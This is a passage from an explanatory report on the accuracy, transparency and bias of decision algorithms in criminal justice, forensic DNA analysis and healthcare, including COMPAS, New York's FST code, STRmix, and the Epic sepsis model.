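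In the 2018 study to which equivant replied, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online. Each of 400 participants read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Across 1,000 defendants, the participants' pooled answers were 67 per cent accurate, statistically the same as the 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only age and number of previous convictions, and it was 67 per cent accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

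The result of the comparison with lay people depended on the set-up. In the original experiment, participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and the descriptions contained little except strong predictors. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced the result under those conditions and then changed them, using 645 participants and four sets of cases. For violent rearrest in Broward, which happened to 11 per cent of defendants, participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would be equally accurate, so Lin and colleagues also checked how well people and models ranked defendants by risk.

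In one state, where 9 per cent of people returned to prison, participants saw ten extra facts about each person, including some about work and drug use. The half they ranked as riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 74 per cent for an existing commercial checklist and 80 per cent for a statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted. Judges see far messier information and rarely learn how a case turned out, so they probably resemble the participants who received no feedback. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes evidence that judges release defendants with a 75 per cent risk of crime nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk.

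Lin's result is a good argument for using a formula, but it offers little support for using a complicated one. The best model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors that anyone could publish. It improved when it had more factors, so a two-factor rule may lose some accuracy where more detailed records exist. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from 2022, found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

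Rudin offers a technical explanation for why simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones. Limited data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, known collectively as a Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains a simple model. She does not claim to have proved that this holds in every field. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, so a court's view of a person may depend on which of them it happened to choose. COMPAS and the pooled participants in Dressel and Farid's study, for example, gave the same prediction for only 69.2 per cent of defendants.

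Another reason is that nobody predicts reoffending very well. A short list does not have to be very accurate to match a model that is wrong about one person in three.

### Scans and free text

The comparisons so far all use data in meaningful columns, such as age and number of convictions. A scan is a grid of pixels, so a points table has nothing to count. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she proposes redesigning the network so that it classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. In one example, which is far from medical imaging, the network compares a bird's throat with the throat of a known sparrow. Such networks are harder to train, though she says they have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

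Opaque models already help doctors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports an experiment in which 109 clinicians averaged 66.2 per cent balanced accuracy alone and 72.3 per cent with an image model's predictions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas correctly identified and the share of harmless moles correctly cleared. A hospital that refused every opaque model would have to give up gains like this or find a readable model that matched them.

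Free text, such as a doctor's notes, poses a similar problem, because somebody has to turn the words into factors before a short model can use them. Rudin did this with repair tickets for New York's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent, and the larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and building better factors. But the project dates from 2010, so it is weak evidence against today's language models, which process text directly.

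### Whether readers catch the mistakes

Rudin wrote in The ALI Adviser that transparent models are "strictly better for the justice system in every possible way". One supposed advantage is that people who can see a model's calculation will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

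In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same flats. Some got no model, and the rest got one that used either two or eight features, with its calculation either visible or hidden. By design, the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

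People who could see the two-feature model's calculation were best at guessing its output. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. They would have done better on average by copying the two-feature model's predictions.

The last flat was a test of whether people would catch an error. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

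Information overload seems to explain why participants who could see the model's calculation were worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those shown the calculation then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, their disadvantage essentially disappeared when a note was added to point out that a flat was unusual. A court could easily adopt both measures by asking judges for a provisional view before they see a score and by marking cases unlike those the model was trained on.

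The finding may not carry over to judges. The participants were lay people paid a few dollars to estimate the prices of flats, with only brief practice beforehand and no opposing lawyer to point out the model's errors. They were also making decisions, whereas much of Rudin's argument concerns analysts who have time to examine a model in detail.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted small decision trees to 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates at bail hearings around Houston. The magistrates were deciding whether to release someone on a personal bond, which requires no cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers collected every tree that fitted nearly as well as the best one. In about 18 per cent of cases, none of those trees predicted the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation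 every time. Some forms contained errors, such as ticked boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. In other cases, the magistrate knew about events outside the county or had heard details of the offence that the database did not record.

Here, readable models did lead people to real errors, because the researchers went on to pull the forms. But the same search also picked out magistrates who were properly weighing how badly a victim had been hurt, so a poor fit is only a reason to look. (The study's headline result, that small trees matched at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the magistrates, is flattering. The researchers had already removed the cases that no good tree could predict.)

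Recent experiments with clinicians mostly test explanations added to image models, and the results are mixed. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, explanations did not improve accuracy further. A 2025 follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a further gain, from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, though 20 of the dermatologists got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies as at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions. They reached 88.5 per cent when they also saw explanations, but that additional gain could easily be due to chance.

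Average accuracy does not show whether explanations help when the model is wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of software that identifies genetic syndromes from faces, found that wrong predictions led some participants to abandon correct answers. Those who also saw an explanation lost slightly more confidence in such cases, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the explanation had helped.

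Clinicians may want to see the data behind a model's estimate rather than the calculation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team whose model estimated the risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers first released it without explanations, to learn what doctors would ask for. They expected questions about its inner workings, but a clinician asked to see the video the model had analyzed. The team then had the idea of picking out the clips with the highest risk, so that clinicians could watch them again and judge for themselves.

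### What a readable formula leaves out

A short form reduces data-entry errors but does not eliminate them. If staff got 1 per cent of entries wrong at random, about one PSA form in twelve would contain a mistake, which would affect many people in a busy court. Angelino and colleagues note that miscalculated PSA scores in serious criminal cases have already led to a lawsuit.

Definitions can matter as much as mistakes. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Two people who miss the same kind of hearing may therefore have different records because one judge was more lenient. A citation counts as a new arrest, even though an officer can issue one without taking anyone into custody. The Communications of the ACM column criticises many risk tools for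 lumping felony and misdemeanour arrests together, although the law calls for judges to consider how serious the danger is. It argues that developers should explain why they chose their factors and weights, as well as what those are.

The reasons for a formula's design have to come from documents outside the formula. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* explains that earlier tools combined the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one number, and that the PSA's designers deliberately separated them. The separation matters in practice because a forgetful defendant may need only a reminder. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 8* goes further and asks governments to open the training data and design of every risk tool to researchers.

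The points also don't determine what should happen to the person. Each area writes its own matrix matching scores to conditions of release, so the same published score can have different consequences in neighbouring counties.

The table also doesn't show how well the assessment works locally. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) compared scores with outcomes in one South Dakota county. The score for new arrests did a fair job of separating higher-risk people from lower-risk people, but the score for missing court did not separate them. Both scores predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native American people.

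## Reading the source code: forensic DNA software

The programs that laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples do far more arithmetic than a one-page points table, and a jury hears only the final number. An outsider can check this number by reading the program's source code or by testing the program on samples whose contents are known. Lawyers and scientists still disagree about how useful each check is.

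### From a mixed sample to a number

Forensic laboratories examine DNA at places, or loci, where people tend to differ. A person has two variants (alleles) at each locus, one from each parent. Laboratory equipment turns a sample into a chart with a peak for every allele it detects. If the sample came from one person, each locus has one or two peaks, and an analyst can compare them with a suspect's by eye.

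A gun or a door handle may carry DNA from several people. Such mixtures have become more common as laboratory methods have grown more sensitive, according to *Developments in forensic DNA analysis*, and they often contain very little DNA. Some alleles then go undetected (drop-out), and stray fragments can add peaks that belong to none of the contributors (drop-in). Two people may also share an allele, so a tall peak could come from one large contribution or two smaller ones.

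Probabilistic genotyping software deals with this in roughly four steps:

1. An analyst decides which peaks are real and estimates how many people contributed.
2. The program tries out combinations of DNA profiles that could have produced the peaks. STRmix, which most US forensic DNA laboratories use, generates millions of them.
3. The program calculates how probable the peaks would be if the suspect had contributed, and how probable they would be if an unrelated stranger had contributed instead.
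4. It divides the first probability by the second.

The result is the likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(peaks, if the suspect contributed) / Pr(peaks, if a stranger did)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A ratio of 1 supports neither conclusion, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. *When algorithms testify* notes that the process is not fully automatic, because an analyst oversees the important decisions and an expert works out how to present the result in court.

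The ratio is easy to mistake for the odds of guilt. In a city of eight million, as many as 800 people who never touched the gun could score 10,000 or more by chance, so a jury needs other evidence to decide whether a defendant with that score touched it.

Programs usually calculate a ratio for each locus and multiply the ratios together. If 14 loci each give a ratio of 2, and a fifteenth gives 0.05 because the sample lacks the suspect's alleles there, the product is about 819. Without the fifteenth locus, it would be 16,384.

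### What the first reader found in New York's code

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. A state commission approved it after the office tested it on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA. The office started using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately for maintenance, and brought it back in June with changes that it did not report to the commission. By 2017 it had used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations, according to Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*.

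For years the office refused to let defence experts examine the code, even under a protective order requiring secrecy. In 2016 a federal judge ordered it to hand the code over. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits the first review to Nathan Adams, an engineer at a forensic consultancy in Ohio. Adams found a function that discarded data, which contradicted the office's sworn testimony and published papers. ProPublica and a Yale legal clinic later asked the court to unseal the material. The judge did so in late 2017, and ProPublica posted the code online.

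At each locus, the function CheckFrequencyForRemoval adds up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four reference populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic). If the total reaches 97 per cent in any population, the function removes that locus from the calculation without telling the analyst. The office seems to have added the function as a workaround because the totals sometimes exceeded 100 per cent, which makes no sense.

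Nearly everybody would match at a locus like this, so a match is weak evidence against a suspect, but a mismatch can be good evidence in the suspect's favour. The function deletes the locus in both cases. In the invented example above, deleting the fifteenth locus would raise the ratio from 819 to 16,384, moving it from "strong" to "very strong" support for the prosecution on the office's verbal scale.

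Eugene Lien, an assistant director of the office, stated in a 2017 affidavit that the change had not affected the program's methodology and so had not needed the commission's approval. Matthews and her colleagues tested this by running FST with the function on and then off, using the office's 439 mixtures, for which the true contributors were known. The researchers were independent of the office, but they included Adams and two people from the Legal Aid Society, so they were not independent of the dispute. The function deleted data from 104 of the mixtures, or 24 per cent. The researchers then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with the profiles of 700 people who had not contributed.

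| | True contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal label changed | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Share of labels changed where the ratio was between 0.001 and 1,000 | 17.5% | 39.1% |
| Function turned an inclusion into an exclusion | 3 | 5 |
| Function turned an exclusion into an inclusion | 1 | 4 |

The function barely changed most results, and it did not generally work against innocent people. Of the labels that changed for non-contributors, about 70 moved in the person's favour and about 40 moved against. FST wrongly included 23 non-contributors whether the function was on or off, though not all the same people. The false inclusions were stronger with the function on, when nine of the 23 had a label of "moderate" or above, compared with five when it was off. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the office had set out to disadvantage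 defendants.

Lien's statement still looks wrong. The function changed how a laboratory would have described the evidence in about 150 comparisons, mostly ones where the evidence was not already overwhelming. A defendant in one of these cases could not have known that the program had deleted anything.

### Two programs, one sample

FST did something its makers had not described. Programs can also give very different answers without any hidden functions or coding mistakes.

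Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal case in which experts had run the same item of evidence through two programs. Public laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed one, STRmix, and the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics developed the other, TrueAllele. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele's ratio favoured the same hypothesis but was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. A juror could easily dismiss the first result yet treat the second as close to proof.

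Thompson went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to several choices:

- The programs used different modelling methods and parameters.
- The analyses had different analytic thresholds. (This is the height below which a laboratory dismisses a peak as noise.)
- They differed over the mixture ratio, meaning how much of the DNA came from each person.
- TrueAllele used an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci.

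Cybergenetics (2023) replied that TrueAllele had analysed all the data and STRmix only about 10 per cent of it, and that both programs were right given their different methods. The company also pointed out that Thompson had been working for the prosecutor. Its point about the data has some merit, because the two programs' outputs are closer when analysts give them more similar inputs.

"Both right" is also a defensible answer, because a likelihood ratio depends on the model. No mixture has one true ratio, even when the laboratory made it and knows whose DNA is in it. Testers can check only whether contributors tend to get high ratios and other people low ones. Reading the code would show how each program treats a faint peak, but not which treatment is better. Thompson recommends more testing on known samples that closely resemble the evidence in the case. He also wants clearer reporting standards,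 since he thinks experts routinely present both programs' results in misleading ways.

### Pickett and Caneiro

In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed a defendant's experts to examine TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. The court also treated the standards of computer science, as well as those of forensic genetics, as relevant to a judge's decision about whether such software is reliable. It did not decide what reviewers of the code have to find, or what follows if they find nothing.

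Both questions came up in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. Prosecutors charged Caneiro with murdering his brother, sister-in-law, nephew and niece, who died at their home in Colts Neck in November 2018. Two laboratories used STRmix on DNA from items such as jeans and gloves, and the defence asked the court to exclude the results. Judge Marc Lemieux (2025) writes that two defence experts had read the STRmix code.

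Adams, one of them, had three days with version 2.5.11 and never managed to build a working copy, so he could not confirm that the laboratory had run the same version. He said he had raised the problem with the developer's local lawyer, but Lemieux found that he had not asked for the help offered, either then or in the eight months before he finished his report. Adams also hinted at flaws he had seen in earlier reviews but said confidentiality terms prevented him from describing them. This counted against his credibility, although secrecy was a condition of seeing the code.

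Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, read both versions of the program in the case and called the code "quite good". He noticed that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. But the defence had not hired him to look for bugs, and he did not run the program. The defence conceded that it had found no bugs in either version.

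### The case for testing

STRmix's developers say that the coding errors they know of were found by testing the program, using it or repeating its calculations. Reading the code then helped to trace the odd results to their causes. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, testified that testing known samples is the best way to reveal errors. Lemieux agreed, and wrote that such tests had uncovered every coding error in STRmix to date. Elsewhere in the ruling, he says that a criminologist in California found three errors by recalculating the program's output by hand. The two statements are not quite consistent, but in neither does he credit code review with finding an error.

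Researchers have tested the software extensively. One study pooled results from 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures of three to six people's DNA. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists published work on many subjects, including very faint samples and the effect of shared alleles. Buckleton put the number of comparisons with non-contributors at nine billion, but the number and variety of mixtures matter more, because a single mixture can be compared with every available profile. In the FST study, 40 mixtures yielded 28,000 comparisons.

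In 2016, the International Society for Forensic Genetics sided with the developers, saying it did not consider reading source code a useful way to establish facts in court. It also said that developers should make the code available if the legal system asks for it and their commercial interests are protected.

### The case for independent verification

In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, deputy public defender Tamar Lerer (2025) asked for independent verification and validation, a software engineering process more demanding than either a code review or tests on known samples. People outside the development team check the program against a detailed list of what it must do, then check that it meets the needs of those who depend on it. A voluntary engineering standard, IEEE 1012, describes the process and calls for more independence where a failure would do more harm. Lerer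 argued that, by that standard, nobody had properly verified either version of STRmix. She added that a defendant's code review could never replace the full process. What happened to Adams and Martin gives that last point some support, whoever was to blame.

The defence's engineers also objected that STRmix's developers had written the requirements document after the program. Such a document tends to describe what the program already does, so it is a poor standard for checking the program. However, Adams acknowledged that STRmix had come closer to meeting IEEE 1012 than any of its competitors.

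Lemieux rejected the argument and admitted the evidence. He noted that the standard does not bind forensic laboratories, and he considered a program's development history a poor guide to whether it works. He also refused to class STRmix as a safety-critical system. He reasoned that a car crashes when its brakes fail, but a DNA result reaches a jury only through an expert whom the defence can cross-examine.

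He had good reason to be unimpressed by the engineers, who could not point to any error in the program's output. His faith in cross-examination seems less justified, because lawyers can challenge an expert only about what they can find out, and FST was in use for five years before a defence expert saw its code.

FST is also evidence against the claim that testing is enough. Testers who use known samples look for results that seem wrong. With the data-dropping function on, FST gave plausible results and wrongly included the same number of people as before. A laboratory that checked only its error rate would probably have noticed nothing. Adams found the function because he was comparing the code with what the office had said about it. The later tests were still needed to measure the function's effect, which he could hardly have done by reading the code.

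Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions on the same 439 mixtures would have exposed the change without anyone reading the code. But outsiders did not have either version. Even Matthews and her colleagues could only imitate the original by switching the function off, because the office never published the earlier code. STRmix is easier to check in this way, because its standard output includes every step of the calculation and a patient analyst can redo it. However, its only published developmental validation dates from 2016, before either version in Caneiro existed. Lemieux accepted testimony that the developers had also tested later versions and that journals have little interest in publishing repeat validations.

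### What the jury had to weigh

A program may be unsuited to a particular sample even if its code has passed review and it has a long record of tests. According to Lerer, Bode Technology, the private laboratory in the case, had tested no mixtures in which the smaller contributor supplied less than 5 per cent of the DNA. STRmix estimated that Caneiro supplied 3 per cent of the DNA on the outside of one glove, and gave a likelihood ratio of 200 million for him.

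Relatives are a further difficulty, because the usual ratio compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger. Family members share many alleles, so someone who never touched an object can get a high ratio if a parent or sibling did. Bode assumed that the outside of another glove carried DNA from two people, and compared it with Caneiro and the four victims. All five ratios were above 1. Caneiro's was 1,900, and the victims' were 48 billion, 9,000, 2,600 and 85. If there were only two contributors, at least three of those ratios supported the presence of people whose DNA was not there. Bode reported that only one pair could have been present together, and that Caneiro was half of it. But a juror who heard only "1,900" would not have known that two of the victims had higher ratios for the same place in the mixture.

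Lemieux left such doubts for cross-examination. At the trial in early 2026, a DNA analyst testified that jeans and gloves from Caneiro's basement showed strong evidence of his niece's DNA, according to News 12 New Jersey. The jury convicted Caneiro on every count in under five hours. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the STRmix results contributed to the verdict. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2026) refused a new trial in April and set sentencing for 19 May. The defence had argued, among other things, that Lemieux had been hostile to its lead lawyer in front of the jury.

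### EuroForMix, the open alternative

Much of the argument in Caneiro was about how long Adams had to read the code, what he was allowed to say about it, and which version he was reading. EuroForMix avoids most of these disputes because its code is public. A defence expert can run it on the evidence at home, compare one version with the next, and publish any mistakes they find. Researchers can also adapt it to process thousands of samples at once, which many programs built for casework cannot do.

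*DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, calls EuroForMix the first open-source program of the fully continuous kind, which uses peak heights as well as positions. The review reports that the ratios from EuroForMix and STRmix agreed to four significant figures on samples from one person and were generally within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. This is reassuring about both programs, but two programs can agree because they share a mistaken assumption, and comparing their results is not a review of EuroForMix's code.

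If the laboratory used STRmix, a defendant can get a second result from EuroForMix, but this does not show how STRmix calculated the result that the jury will hear. If the two results disagree, the court again faces the problem that Thompson described.

Judges have given laboratories little reason to switch to open programs. The test that Lemieux applied covers standards, peer review, testing and error rates, and acceptance by other scientists. It does not require public code, so an open program would probably have to pass the same test as a secret one. Peer review might be easier to show for an open program, since Lemieux counted even a defence expert's reading of the code as a form of it. Courts readily admit secret programs. Cybergenetics gives its own tally in the title of *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026). In New York, Judge Karen Gopee denied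 a 2025 request for a hearing on STRmix's reliability, although the defence argued that the sample might contain DNA from five or more people.

Matthews and her colleagues would apply pressure earlier, when a laboratory buys software with public money. They want buyers to require, or at least reward, open code, public records of known bugs, and access to the developer's test plans and results. They would also like developers to pay outsiders who find mistakes, since a defendant who reports one now is likely to be told that he is complaining only because he is guilty.

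## Tracing bias to the data and the target in healthcare algorithms

Nathan Adams found the hidden function in New York's DNA program because the code did not match its makers' description. Reading code is much less useful when a program works as intended but its makers chose the wrong thing for it to predict. This happens easily in healthcare, where hospitals want to know who is ill or about to become ill but have bills, orders and test results on file. Developers have to pick a target variable from those files, and a poor choice can disadvantage a group of patients even if every later step is correct.

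### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to identify the patients who most need the help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, without naming its maker.

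The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. They obtained the insurance data that went into the algorithm, the scores it produced, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They also knew the target variable. They had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

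The researchers first compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At a given score, Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

The researchers then checked the scores against the official target, the patient's total medical costs in the following year, and found almost no bias. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. An auditor who tested only for calibration on cost would have passed the algorithm.

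Both results can be true because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For a given number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, an accurate forecast of spending makes Black patients look healthier than they are, and leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this.

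### Changing the target

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. This is a generous estimate of what a better algorithm could do, because the researchers used information about how ill people turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance, and never gave a place to a sick white patient from below the cut-off.

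The researchers also ran an experiment closer to what a developer could do. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
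| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients it selected also accounted for about a quarter less spending, so cost was a defensible target if the programme exists mainly to save money. It was also the usual target in the industry. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce costs across the board. The programmes work mainly by preventing crises in people with chronic illnesses, and either of the other targets seems better for that purpose.

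Doctors helped decide who enrolled, so they could have corrected for bias in the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9 per cent.

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its national data and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to improve a later version of the product. This is good evidence that the fix worked in testing, but not that it reached patients.

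An auditor may need little data to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the less biased target in this case from 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available.

Adding inputs to a model does not reliably make up for a bad target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case in a wider argument about stand-ins such as cost and arrest. More inputs can make a model better at predicting the stand-in but worse at predicting what people care about. For instance, where someone lives may help predict arrest mainly because of where police patrol.

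### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of US hospitals, sells a model meant to warn doctors about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes. It was a form of logistic regression, so an expert could probably have understood it, but it was proprietary.

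Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's academic health system. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. That is about as good as COMPAS was at predicting reoffending. The study's published totals imply the following counts when a score of 6 or more triggers an alert:

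| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while generating alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had also noticed most of the cases the model caught. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the target variable for the tool's lower accuracy. Epic's developers had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. They had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned when doctors recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh objected to Epic's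 choice of what to measure, which he thought was of little use to a hospital, rather than to its calculations.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much a sepsis prediction model depended on what doctors had already done. They measured its performance on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time using scores up to a different point in the stay.

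| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Before any sign of treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or the blood tests doctors order when they suspect sepsis, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that it used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about a risk the doctor had already recognized.

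Epic objected to the 2021 study. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company said the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently, and had ignored two earlier studies. Rescaling the scores would not have raised the AUC, which depends only on their order. Retraining the model on local patients might have, since its performance varied a great deal between hospitals.

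Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sites came from one study, in which the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. Every site's AUC was below the range Epic had reported.

### The second version

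Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The study therefore cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced it. Version 2 has a different target, an international definition called Sepsis-3, which requires evidence of both a suspected infection and organ damage. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and it is a more complicated model that combines many decision trees. Epic made these changes together, so the published comparisons cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new target.

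Version 2 of the sepsis model improved on the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. All four had trained version 2 on their own patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
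| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far too many alerts or far too few.

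These results may overstate version 2's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Doctors also saw the alerts, which might have led them to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study identified sepsis partly by those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

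They also compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no sign that version 2 worked unusually badly for any of them. This is only partly reassuring, because the study counted a case of sepsis only if the patient eventually had cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the overlooked patients will be missing from the outcome data, much as undetected crimes are missing from arrest records.

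An auditor's choice of target can change the result as much as a developer's. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared the same scores with three established definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
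|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

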